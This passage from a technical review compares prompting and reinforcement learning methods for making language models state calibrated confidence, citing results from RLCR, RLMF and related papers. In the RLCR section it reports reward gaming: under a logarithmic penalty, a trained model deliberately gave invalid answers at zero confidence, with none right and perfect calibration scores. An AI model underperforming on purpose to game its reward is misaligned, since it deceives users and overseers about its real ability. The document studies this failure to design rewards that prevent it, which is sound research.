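On MedQA, most of the gain in calibration remained. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC improved but ECE did not. The confidence interval for accuracy there is more than twice as wide for the plain request as for the trained model, which suggests that the researchers scored the plain request on far fewer questions. The small difference in ECE therefore means little, but the trained model's ECE of 0.293 is clearly poor.

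The error had probably changed direction too. If the trained model had stated 100% confidence in every CommonsenseQA answer, its ECE would have been 0.284, the share it got wrong. Its actual ECE of 0.293 is higher than overconfidence alone could produce, so the model must have been underconfident on at least some answers. Fine-tuning may also have made GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B too cautious on TruthfulQA.

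The split between ECE and AUROC means that the order of the confidences can be useful even when their values are poorly calibrated. Someone checking the trained model's CommonsenseQA answers would catch errors sooner by starting with the least confident ones. But they could not take "80%" literally or reuse a rule such as "accept anything above 70%" that had worked on trivia. They would first need graded answers from the new subject to see how often answers at each confidence level are correct.

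Even the ranking of answers by confidence was much less reliable outside trivia. Training raised AUROC by 0.27 on TriviaQA, 0.16 on MedQA and 0.10 on CommonsenseQA. The probe transferred even worse, so its slightly better ECE on trivia is a weak reason to choose it for questions that differ from its training data.

Wang and colleagues independently tested Rewarding Doubt's method on a newer model, Qwen3-8B. They first trained the model on mathematics with RLVR, then used the method to train only its confidence. On eight mathematics sets, the second stage lowered ECE from 0.315 to 0.169 and raised AUROC from 0.732 to 0.811. On eight sets outside mathematics, including TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.515 to 0.240 and AUROC rose from 0.642 to 0.699. Accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points on the mathematics sets and fell by 0.2 points on the others.

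The original Qwen3-8B, prompted for a confidence, had an ECE of 0.469 and an AUROC of 0.657 on those other sets. Training halved the calibration error on unfamiliar questions but only slightly improved the ranking of answers. With an average gap of 24 percentage points, the stated confidences are still too inaccurate to take at face value.

### Other models and the effect on accuracy

Bani-Harouni and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA experiment on four other models. The arrows run from the plain request to the trained model.

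| Model | ECE | Probe's ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 → 0.026 | 0.015 | 0.677 → 0.879 | 66.6% → 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.533 → 0.148 | 0.019 | 0.598 → 0.907 | 41.9% → 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.362 → 0.130 | 0.099 | 0.582 → 0.893 | 52.4% → 52.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.321 → 0.092 | 0.030 | 0.562 → 0.865 | 66.9% → 68.3% |

AUROC rose by at least 0.2 for every model, but only the two Llama models reached an ECE near 0.02. Even after training with the proper scoring rule, the Qwen models' stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 13 to 15 percentage points on average.

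The probe had a lower ECE for all four, though it was not always applied to the same answers. Its prompt asked for an answer without a confidence, and Qwen2.5 3B got only 25.4% right with that prompt, compared with about 42% when it also stated a confidence.

The paper reports no notable change in accuracy, which is true of the original Llama 3 and both Qwen models. But Llama 3.1's accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points, and chance alone is an unlikely explanation because the 95% confidence intervals barely overlap (65.8–67.5% before training, 64.1–65.9% after). Gemma's accuracy rose by 1.4 points, and its intervals also barely overlap.

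Accuracy changed in both directions, as one might expect from a method that does not optimize it but updates the weights that also produce the answers. The average change across the five models was close to zero, but the method does not guarantee that accuracy will stay the same, so developers should still measure it after training. Kapoor and colleagues avoid this risk by using a separate judge.

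### Seven days of training against repeated sampling

Each training run took seven days on one Nvidia A40, even though the researchers compressed the models to 4-bit precision and trained only a small set of added weights. ConfTuner needed only minutes, so training a model to state its confidence evidently does not require a week of computation. Because the experiments used different models, hardware and data, they do not show which method gives better results for the computation it uses.

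After training, the model needs only a few extra tokens per question, whereas repeated sampling needs ten reasoned answers. If each reasoned answer took one second on the same GPU (an invented figure), the nine extra samples would take a week of computation after about 67,000 questions. A busy service would quickly pass that number, but a researcher with a few thousand questions would use less computation by sampling.

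### Several answers and longer text

Most of the evidence for Rewarding Doubt concerns one short answer per question. The main exception is QAMPARI, where questions have many right answers and the model gives a separate confidence for each answer it lists. The paper reports two different results for the model trained on this task. One table gives an ECE of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.695, and another gives 0.106 and 0.727. Both tables give the same scores for the untrained model (0.532 and 0.605).

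Either result is a large improvement on the plain request, but the choice between them affects the comparison with the probe, which had an ECE of 0.112 and an AUROC of 0.648. With the second pair of figures, the trained model barely beats the probe on ECE but leads by more on AUROC. A model trained only to give single answers also improved on this task, with an ECE of 0.178 and an AUROC of 0.662.

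*LoVeC* (2025) applied a similar logarithmic reward to long answers about people, places and other subjects. It trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. Unlike Rewarding Doubt, it trained the text as well as the confidence, so it also rewarded informative answers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report that factual accuracy and length stayed about the same.

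In one test, the models rated their confidence in the sentences of fixed texts. The ranges below cover three sets of subjects. The calibration error is a version of ECE for sentences that may be partly true, and rank correlation measures how consistently confidence rises with factual accuracy.

| Method | Calibration error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 0.060–0.241 | 0.01–0.09 |
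| Sampling method (LUQ) | 0.215–0.295 | 0.57–0.64 |
| SFT | 0.152–0.259 | 0.51–0.56 |
| RL with the logarithmic reward | 0.025–0.062 | 0.57–0.65 |

The prompted model's confidence scores had almost no relation to which sentences were accurate. The RL-trained model matched the sampling method's ranking and had a much lower calibration error. In a separate timing test with Gemma 2 9B, the trained model processed 792 prompts about 20 times as fast as the sampling method.

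With SFT on the same material, the model learned most of the ranking but remained poorly calibrated. Rewards based on the absolute or squared difference between confidence and factual accuracy also did worse than the logarithmic reward. Combining LUQ with the confidence from another version of LoVeC raised the rank correlation by about 0.05, so the two signals were partly complementary.

All the models in these experiments, including the Qwen3 model that Wang and colleagues used, had between three and nine billion parameters. Larger models may have better internal information about their own errors, but their stated confidence may also be better before training, so it is unclear from these results whether training's advantage over prompting would grow or shrink with size.

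## Training answers and confidence together: RLCR

Rewarding Doubt trains only the confidence a model states, not its answers. A developer who already plans to train a model to reason could reward the answer and the confidence in the same run. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) call this *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR) in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The method adds one term to the usual right-or-wrong reward.

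An RLCR model writes its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of what could be wrong with that answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. One test question asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, but the researchers had removed the paragraphs that gave it. The RLCR model wrote that the remaining text only mentioned French and Italian films he had appeared in, and answered "French" with 40% confidence. A model trained with ordinary RLVR asserted that he was American. The answer key had "Lithuanian-born French", so neither answer matched, but the RLCR response at least gave readers a reason to check.

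### Why the reward favours right answers

With c for the stated confidence and y for the outcome (1 or 0), the reward is:

Reward = y − (c − y)²

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 |

Adding two goals together could have set them against each other, because a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score. Damani and colleagues prove that this reward gives a model no incentive to fail on purpose. The average Brier penalty for an answer with a true chance p of being right is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), and the answer earns p on average for correctness, so:

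Expected reward = p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

When the stated confidence c equals p, the last term is zero and the expected reward is p². Because p² rises with p, a model that reports its confidence this way always has a higher expected reward for a likelier answer. The expected reward is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, 0.09 for one with a 30% chance, and zero for a deliberately wrong one.

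The logarithmic rule also rewards honest confidence, but it fails this second test. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right and the model reports 50% confidence, the expected reward is 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. The model would earn more, a reward of 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward with the Brier penalty | Expected reward with the logarithmic penalty |
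|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Under the logarithmic version, an honest attempt earns less on average than a deliberate error whenever its chance of success is below about 65%. To preserve the incentive to answer correctly, the penalty for a right answer must not exceed the penalty for a wrong answer at the same confidence by more than the reward for being right. For the Brier rule, the difference between the penalties is (1 − c)² − c² = 1 − 2c, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic rule, it is log((1 − c)/c), which grows without limit as c approaches zero. Clipping confidence at 0.001, as in Rewarding Doubt, would cap the difference at about 6.9, so a developer could restore the incentive to answer correctly by giving 7 points for a right answer instead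 of 1.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) derives the same reward, up to a factor of two, by scoring a model that answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, then adding up the scores over all possible thresholds.

Damani and colleagues tested the prediction with a guessing game. They showed the model up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and asked it to guess the next one. The prompt also allowed it to give an invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained with the logarithmic version, Qwen2.5-7B did this on nearly every question, getting 0% right but achieving a perfect ECE and Brier score. When trained with the Brier version, it got 34.4% right with an ECE of 0.02.

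The logarithmic version did not collapse on HotpotQA, where it reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07. Damani and colleagues think that whether a model games the reward depends on the data and the model's size. The guessing game's prompt also stated the losing answer, which made it easy for the model to find. A model trained on the Brier penalty alone, without the correctness term, soon wrote empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, even though it had first been trained to answer HotpotQA questions.

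### Results on HotpotQA and six other datasets

The main experiment trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no chat training, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with only one, and a third with neither, so the text often lacked information the model needed. A second copy of the model trained on the same questions with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. The out-of-domain figures are averages over six datasets: TriviaQA, SimpleQA, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

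| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | Out-of-domain: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, prompted | 39.7% / 0.53 / 0.54 | 53.3% / 0.40 / 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9% / 0.46 / 0.50 |
| RLVR, probability of the answer's tokens | 63.0% / 0.36 / 0.72 | 53.9% / 0.42 / 0.60 |
| RLVR with a separate 7B classifier | 63.0% / 0.07 / 0.66 | 53.9% / 0.24 / 0.58 |
| RLVR, then RL on the confidence only | 62.0% / 0.08 / 0.53 | 52.8% / 0.25 / 0.57 |
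| RLCR | 62.1% / 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2% / 0.21 / 0.68 |

RLCR did not clearly reduce accuracy on HotpotQA. Its accuracy differed from RLVR's by 0.9 percentage points, and the margin of error on each figure is about 3 points. Out-of-domain accuracy was slightly higher than with RLVR, almost entirely because RLCR did better on the two mathematics sets.

Most of the fall in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 could have been achieved without training. The RLVR model's ECE equals its error rate both on HotpotQA (37.0%) and on the other questions (46.1%), so it must have stated close to 100% confidence almost every time. Replacing every "100%" with "63%" would have brought its ECE on HotpotQA near zero. RLCR's real contribution was to rank answers better, raising AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Some of the information needed for this was already in the RLVR model, whose token probabilities ranked its HotpotQA answers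 slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, though they did worse than RLCR on unfamiliar questions.

Training only the confidence was less effective here than training it along with the answers. Damani and colleagues adapted Rewarding Doubt's approach by starting from the finished RLVR model and updating only the analysis and confidence. ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC barely changed. They suspect that the RLVR model was a poor starting point, which seems plausible because it always expressed certainty. Confidence-only training raised AUROC much more for Bani-Harouni and colleagues, so this result doesn't settle whether training answers and confidence together is better.

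RLCR's out-of-domain average ECE of 0.21 combines overconfidence and underconfidence on different datasets. On TriviaQA, RLCR was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.06. On SimpleQA, it got 12.1% right and had an ECE of 0.34, which must come mainly from overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, it got 91.3% right and had an ECE of 0.30, so it was far too underconfident, much as Rewarding Doubt was on the same dataset. RLVR almost always reported certainty, which gave it an ECE of only 0.09 on CommonsenseQA because nearly all its answers were right. RLCR's confidence scores were still better at separating right answers from wrong ones there, with an AUROC of 0.73 against RLVR's 0.50.

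Results on other models were in the same direction but weaker. With OLMo 2 7B on HotpotQA, RLCR had an ECE of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for RLVR, and an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.51. With Qwen3-8B, ECE fell only from 0.36 to 0.23 on HotpotQA. On the other datasets, ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.17 and AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.71.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a less successful attempt to train Qwen3-14B with an RLCR-style reward. After 437 training steps, the average stated confidence was still between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers tuned these runs only lightly, so the failure is better evidence that the method needs some care than that it cannot work on larger models.

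### Separating the prompt from the training

RLCR rewards calibration and also prompts the model to analyse its uncertainty before it states a number. The analysis is supposed to cover specific places where the reasoning could be wrong, ambiguities in the question, and alternative approaches that would lead to other answers. To see how much each change contributes, Damani and colleagues gave this prompt to the RLVR model and told the RLCR model to skip the analysis. This is the closest their study comes to directly comparing prompting with training.

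| Training and prompt | HotpotQA: ECE / tokens | Out-of-domain: ECE / tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR, no analysis | 0.37 / 92 | 0.46 / 142 |
| RLVR, prompted to analyse | 0.34 / 224 | 0.39 / 221 |
| RLCR, told to skip the analysis | 0.09 / 113 | 0.26 / 179 |
| RLCR with the analysis | 0.03 / 249 | 0.21 / 300 |

On HotpotQA, the prompt alone lowered ECE by 0.03 and the training without the analysis lowered it by 0.28. Out of domain, the reductions were 0.07 and 0.20, so training's lead over prompting shrank from 0.25 to 0.13. Training was still clearly ahead, but about half of its advantage depended on testing the model on the kind of question used in training.

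The training looks less impressive when judged by Brier score, because most of the improvement over RLVR came from correcting the general level of confidence. On HotpotQA, a model that is right 62% of the time and states 62% confidence on every answer would score about 0.24. RLCR scored 0.23 without the analysis and 0.21 with it, while both RLVR versions scored 0.35 or worse. The analysis therefore accounts for much of RLCR's improvement over stating the same confidence every time.

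Because the answers are short, writing the analysis more than doubled the length of RLCR's responses on HotpotQA, from 113 tokens to 249. It reduced ECE by a further 0.06. Without the analysis, RLCR used 21 more tokens per question than RLVR, and its accuracy was about the same (61.7% against 63.0%). A developer who pays for every token could reasonably train with the analysis and switch it off after training.

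The analyses seem to contain useful information. Damani and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict whether an answer was correct from the text of the response, with the stated confidence removed. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better on RLCR's responses than on RLVR's. Classifiers with 7 billion parameters did about equally well on both, perhaps because a large enough classifier can detect the weaknesses in a solution without the analysis.

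The two-by-two design does not cleanly separate the effects of training and analysis. The RLCR model that skipped the analysis had written one throughout its training, so the experiment does not show what the reward would achieve without it. The prompted RLVR model had been trained to produce only reasoning and an answer, and it came from a base model that Damani and colleagues describe as poor at following instructions. It wrote longer responses when prompted, but it may have had little ability to turn an analysis into a number. The version without analysis was tested even more crudely. The researchers appended the start of a sentence about confidence to the finished response and let the model fill in the number.

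### Better analyses and lost accuracy in mathematics

In a second set of runs, Damani and colleagues trained models on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. RLCR's analyses were often generic and did not refer to particular steps of the solution. To improve them, the researchers added a short supervised fine-tuning warm-up before the RL. They took the base model's solutions to 500 problems, had the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write an analysis of each, and fine-tuned the base model on the solutions and analyses together. The warm-up examples contained no confidence scores, so the model still had to learn those from the reward.

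| Method | Mathematics: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | Other subjects: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 72.9% / 0.26 / 0.47 | 52.5% / 0.49 / 0.52 |
| RLVR with a separate classifier | 72.9% / 0.10 / 0.78 | 52.5% / 0.33 / 0.55 |
| RLCR | 72.7% / 0.10 / 0.67 | 50.9% / 0.25 / 0.60 |
| Warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2% / 0.08 / 0.78 | 43.8% / 0.18 / 0.66 |
| Warm-up, then RLCR, with one line added to the prompt | 72.5% / 0.09 / 0.75 | 49.8% / 0.21 / 0.62 |

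The warm-up gave the best calibration in mathematics and elsewhere, but accuracy on other subjects dropped to 43.8%, seven points lower than RLCR without the warm-up. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 77.6%. Accuracy in mathematics hardly changed, so testing on mathematics alone would have missed these drops.

Damani and colleagues first suspected that the model had forgotten what it knew, but when they read its responses, they found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. They added a line to the prompt telling it not to answer with numbers unless the question was about mathematics, and accuracy recovered to 49.8%. Most of the loss came from a habit that a prompt could correct once a developer noticed it.

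The correction also removed part of the calibration gain. ECE on other subjects rose from 0.18 to 0.21 and AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62. Misplaced numbers may have been easy to recognize as wrong, which would have made the earlier figures look better than they should have.

The separate classifier did better in this experiment than on HotpotQA. On mathematics problems, it matched plain RLCR's ECE and ranked answers much better, without affecting the solutions. However, it needs a second large model for every answer, and its calibration was worse than RLCR's on other subjects.

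### Is one analysis prompt a fair test of prompting?

Damani and colleagues conclude that rewarding calibration works much better than prompting alone, but they tested prompting with only one set of instructions on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) reports that no prompt style consistently gave the best calibration across models and datasets, and *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that rewording the request for confidence has more effect on models of up to 32 billion parameters. Their prompt could easily have been a poor match for the model.

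*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* checks this more directly by testing the same analysis prompt on four other models. The tests used HotpotQA, without the supporting paragraphs, and MedCaseReasoning, which asks for a diagnosis from a clinical case. Compared with a plain request for reasoning and a confidence, the analysis prompt lowered ECE in only five of the eight combinations of model and dataset, and it lowered accuracy in six. GPT-4.1's ECE on the clinical cases rose from 0.263 to 0.349. The modest effect in the two-by-two experiment may therefore reflect this particular prompt as much as the limits of prompting in general.

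The same researchers proposed a better prompt, which tells the model to list several possible answers and give each a confidence, so that the confidences add up to 1. The answer with the highest confidence becomes the final answer. On multiple-choice questions, the list covers all the options. On open questions, the model proposes a few candidates and always includes "None of the above", which receives the probability that none of those candidates is correct.

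For example, on a multiple-choice question about the rules for advertisements, the model stated 98% confidence in option I when given the plain prompt. Asked for its two best guesses, it gave 95% to I and 35% to another option, although only one could be right. With the distribution prompt, its first probabilities added up to 115%. It then worked through the options again and settled on 60% for I, 15%, 10% and 5% for three others, and 2% for each of the remaining five.

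Unlike the older top-k format, this prompt requires the confidences to add up to exactly 1, which addresses a problem that RLCR did not fix. When Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to the same question, their trained model's confidences in conflicting answers added up to about 1 on HotpotQA but to more than 1 on unfamiliar datasets.

The following results come from methods that need no training. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC. The multiple-choice figures are averages over MedQA, MMLU-Pro and MedXpertQA (a harder medical set), and the open figures are averages over HotpotQA and MedCaseReasoning.

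| Model and question type | Plain confidence | Two guesses | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, multiple-choice | 0.425 / 0.658 | 0.393 / 0.655 | 0.202 / 0.670 |
| Qwen3-4B, open | 0.630 / 0.645 | 0.570 / 0.640 | 0.331 / 0.681 |
| Qwen3-30B, multiple-choice | 0.313 / 0.656 | 0.302 / 0.645 | 0.171 / 0.680 |
| Qwen3-30B, open | 0.519 / 0.626 | 0.477 / 0.634 | 0.274 / 0.681 |
| GPT-4.1, multiple-choice | 0.263 / 0.648 | 0.178 / 0.734 | 0.136 / 0.760 |
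| GPT-4.1, open | 0.277 / 0.679 | 0.186 / 0.705 | 0.100 / 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-V3, multiple-choice | 0.241 / 0.689 | 0.195 / 0.707 | 0.143 / 0.733 |
| DeepSeek-V3, open | 0.285 / 0.712 | 0.242 / 0.671 | 0.094 / 0.731 |

The distribution prompt had the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC in every row. It reduced ECE by 41% to 67% compared with the plain request, and accuracy changed by no more than about two percentage points. The analysis prompt in the two-by-two experiment had reduced ECE by 8% on HotpotQA and 15% elsewhere. Because the models differ, we can't tell how well the distribution prompt would have worked on the RLVR model, but the results suggest that prompting can do better than the analysis prompt did. The average ECE of GPT-5-mini, which reasons by default, also fell, from 0.154 to 0.104 over the five datasets.

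Part of this gain is arithmetic, since spreading probability over several answers lowers the confidence in the chosen one, which helps any overconfident model. When the researchers dropped the requirement and instead rescaled the model's numbers to add up to 1, GPT-4.1's ECE on multiple-choice questions was lower than with the full prompt (0.109 against 0.136). On open questions, however, its AUROC fell from 0.718 to 0.674. Having the model make the numbers add up itself seems to help it tell its better answers from its worse ones.

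Lower confidence hurts calibration when a model is nearly always right. On MedQA, the distribution prompt raised ECE from 0.029 to 0.096 for DeepSeek-V3, which got about 88% of the questions right, and from 0.053 to 0.073 for GPT-4.1, which got 94% right. The ranking of answers still improved for both models.

### Whether the better prompt still helps after training

The researchers then trained three small models with RLCR's reward, once with each format. In the distribution version, the reward uses only the confidence in the top answer, and a list of confidences that doesn't sum to 1 gets a reward of −1. They trained on MedQA for multiple-choice questions and HotpotQA for open ones, so each average includes both datasets used in training and datasets that were not.

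| Model and question type, after RLCR | Plain confidence | Two guesses | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, multiple-choice | 0.308 / 0.600 | 0.340 / 0.579 | 0.290 / 0.602 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, open | 0.299 / 0.678 | 0.206 / 0.709 | 0.094 / 0.715 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple-choice | 0.318 / 0.624 | 0.261 / 0.699 | 0.180 / 0.705 |
| Qwen3-4B, open | 0.254 / 0.742 | 0.153 / 0.752 | 0.093 / 0.748 |
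| Qwen3-8B base, multiple-choice | 0.276 / 0.672 | 0.200 / 0.667 | 0.152 / 0.680 |
| Qwen3-8B base, open | 0.232 / 0.718 | 0.137 / 0.717 | 0.078 / 0.725 |

The distribution format still had the lowest ECE in every row, although its advantage in AUROC was mostly tiny. For Qwen3-4B, the only model in both tables, training narrowed the ECE gap between the plain and distribution formats from 0.299 to 0.161 on open questions and from 0.223 to 0.138 on multiple-choice questions.

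The averages don't show where the format matters. These are Qwen3-4B's results before and after training on HotpotQA, including a run with Damani and colleagues' analysis prompt.

| Format (Qwen3-4B) | ECE on HotpotQA: before → after | ECE on clinical cases: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.647 → 0.054 | 0.612 → 0.454 |
| Two guesses | 0.572 → 0.045 | 0.568 → 0.260 |
| Analysis prompt | 0.455 → 0.051 | 0.588 → 0.339 |
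| Distribution | 0.322 → 0.029 | 0.340 → 0.156 |

The model became well calibrated on the questions it was trained on with any format, so a developer who cares only about those questions could use the shortest one. On clinical cases, the plain format left an average calibration gap of 45 percentage points after training, nearly three times that of the distribution format. AUROC on those cases stayed at about 0.65 with both formats, so training gave the model a more suitable level of confidence there but did not make it better at identifying which diagnoses were wrong.

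The comparison that bears most directly on training against prompting sets the untrained model with the distribution prompt against the trained model with the plain format. On HotpotQA, training won easily, with an ECE of 0.054 against 0.322. On the other four datasets, the untrained model was better calibrated:

| Dataset (Qwen3-4B) | Distribution prompt, no training: ECE / AUROC | Plain confidence, after RLCR: ECE / AUROC |
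|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.322 / 0.714 | 0.054 / 0.838 |
| MedQA | 0.044 / 0.672 | 0.091 / 0.672 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.091 / 0.773 | 0.174 / 0.668 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.472 / 0.564 | 0.688 / 0.532 |
| MedCaseReasoning | 0.340 / 0.648 | 0.454 / 0.646 |

MedQA was one of the two training sets, so the prompt's advantage extended beyond unfamiliar questions. This is a single model with four billion parameters, and its training on MedQA with the plain format seems to have gone poorly, since AUROC on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.764 to 0.668. The finding still seriously qualifies the two-by-two result, because a model with a strong prompt and no training can match or beat one trained with a weak prompt. The best results on all five datasets came from combining the strong prompt with training.

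Transfer also depended on the training questions. Training Qwen3-4B on the clinical cases instead of HotpotQA lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.647 to 0.582 with the plain format. The researchers suggest that the two datasets require different amounts of reasoning.

The distribution format's one clear weakness is olympiad mathematics, where a solver usually works towards a single result and has no natural list of rivals to compare it with. On the text problems in OlympiadBench, asking Qwen3-4B for a distribution lowered its accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0% and raised ECE from 0.239 to 0.305. After RLCR training on other mathematics problems, accuracy with the same format was 74.0% and ECE was 0.205, slightly better than the trained plain format's 73.7% and 0.229. A developer without access to the weights would therefore do better with the plain format on these problems.

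## Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in one test of hedged language: RLMF

RLCR trains a model to state confidence percentages that match how often it is right. Developers can also use prompting or training to make a model's hedges match its own certainty. Liu and colleagues compared these options in their 2026 paper on *reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback* (RLMF). They tested three methods on the same models, using the ten question sets from the MetaFaith study: an adapted MetaFaith prompt, an SFT method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, and RL.

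### How Faithful Uncertainty Tuning chooses a hedge

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) builds its training examples from the model's own answers, so it needs questions but no answer key. The model answers each of 5,654 PopQA questions ten times. A small classifier compares each answer with the other nine, and the share of those nine that do not contradict it becomes the answer's confidence score. A fixed list then matches each score to a hedge, from "impossible" (up to 10%) through "possible" (40–55%) to "certain" (above 90%).

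Suppose that ten answers about a film's director name A six times, B three times and C once:

| Answer | Other answers that agree | Confidence | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 9 | 56% | "likely" |
| B | 2 of 9 | 22% | "unlikely" |
| C | 0 of 9 | 0% | "impossible" |

Another language model rewrites each answer to include the hedge, or a template adds it as a separate sentence ("It is likely."). The original model then trains on all ten hedged answers. Because A, B and C appear as often as before, the model should learn when to hedge without changing what it answers.

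With OLMo 2 13B, the faithfulness score on PopQA was 0.52 with a plain prompt, 0.58 with a prompt that asked for hedges, and 0.78 after training the model to work hedges into its answers. Training it to put the hedges in separate sentences gave 0.73. Scores on two other sets of factual questions were similar. After training, accuracy was less than four percentage points lower than with the plain prompt. The model trained to work hedges into its answers was 3.0 to 6.6 points less accurate than with the prompt that asked for hedges, which is the closer alternative.

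The method also produces some strange sentences. On PopQA, the tuned model called its own answer "impossible" or "almost impossible" in 54% of its replies. One reply was "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." The hedge list describes answers that the model rarely repeats as if they were almost certainly false. The score counts such replies as faithful, but "I don't know" would be more useful to most readers.

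### How RLMF trains the numbers

RLMF trains a model to write a confidence between 0 and 1 after each sentence. A second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, then replaces the numbers with hedges.

Training starts with a short SFT warm-up that teaches the format. The main stage uses RL on 2,000 PopQA questions, with 32 sampled responses to each. The agreement among responses gives an estimate of the model's intrinsic confidence in every sentence. With c as the stated confidence and g as this estimate, the main reward is:

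Faithfulness reward = 1 − average of (c − g)² over the sentences

This is the Brier rule with the model's own consistency in place of the correctness of its answer. It has a weight of 12 in the total reward. Correctness and factual calibration each have a weight of 1, and two checks on the output format each have a weight of 3.

To ordinary RL, RLMF adds a step in which the model rates, from 0 to 1, how well the confidences in its response match its true confidence. The actual result is the share of sentences where c and g differ by less than 0.10. If a response is more faithful than the average of the 32, RLMF multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage, meaning its lead over that average, by:

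Multiplier = 2 − (predicted share − actual share)²

For example, suppose a response has two sentences and the confidence is faithful in only one of them, so the actual share is 0.5. The multiplier is 2 if the model predicted 0.5, and 1.84 if it predicted 0.9. Responses that are less faithful than average get no multiplier, so a model can't gain by being unfaithful and predicting it correctly.

The researchers also use the model's own ratings to choose its training questions. The model answers candidate questions with hedges and rates how well its wording matched its confidence. The researchers then keep the 1,000 highest-rated and 1,000 lowest-rated examples.

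### Scores on ten tasks

The faithfulness scores below are averages over ten tasks. The prompt and the SFT method produce hedges, while the scores for ordinary RL and in the first RLMF row are computed directly from the numbers.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness / accuracy / Brier score | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness / accuracy / Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.60 / 31% / 0.33 | 0.54 / 55% / 0.31 |
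| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 / 28% / 0.36 | 0.63 / 51% / 0.29 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (SFT) | 0.66 / 31% / 0.29 | 0.67 / 38% / 0.41 |
| Ordinary RL, numbers | 0.77 / 40% / 0.20 | 0.51 / 59% / 0.26 |
| RLMF, numbers | 0.84 / 41% / 0.26 | 0.83 / 57% / 0.19 |
| RLMF, hedges | 0.82 / 41% / 0.26 | 0.83 / 57% / 0.19 |

RLMF with hedges scored 0.15 higher than the prompt on Llama and 0.20 higher on Qwen, without losing accuracy. It also scored higher than much larger models given only a prompt (0.70 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, 0.66 for Gemini-3-Flash and 0.61 for GPT-5).

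Some forms of training did not help. SFT did no better than the prompt on Llama, and on Qwen it gained 0.04 in faithfulness over the prompt but lost 13 points of accuracy. Ordinary RL left Qwen less faithful than the untrained model. Qwen's score rose from 0.53 to 0.75 on PopQA, the dataset used in training, but fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on HaluEval, a test of detecting false statements. Liu and colleagues found that models trained with ordinary RL often wrote nonsense after leaving a format tag open, and changing the training settings did not fix this. Formatting failures may therefore explain part of Qwen's drop.

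Liu and colleagues report that RLMF improves on ordinary RL by up to 63%. That figure comes from Qwen, where ordinary RL did poorly (0.51, against 0.83 for RLMF). On Llama, the improvement was 9%.

Qwen's untrained average is also unusually low because the model scored 0.07 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Without that set, the untrained model averages 0.59 and the prompted one 0.62, so the gain from prompting shrinks from 0.09 to 0.03. The gain from RLMF remains large.

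It is less clear that self-assessment causes the improvement over ordinary RL. Even a prediction that is wrong by 0.3 gives a multiplier of 1.91, so RLMF roughly doubles the weight of nearly every response with above-average faithfulness. A run with a fixed multiplier would separate this from the effect of accurate self-assessment. The size of the multiplier also matters. Raising its range from 1–2 to 2–3 reduced Llama's average from 0.84 to 0.76, and lowering it to 0–1 reduced the average to 0.69.

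The choice of questions also mattered. With the multiplier but without the self-selected questions, Llama scored 0.78 and Qwen 0.76. Ordinary RL in the main table already includes the warm-up and the self-selected questions, so it is a stronger baseline than RL without them.

### What the warm-up contributes

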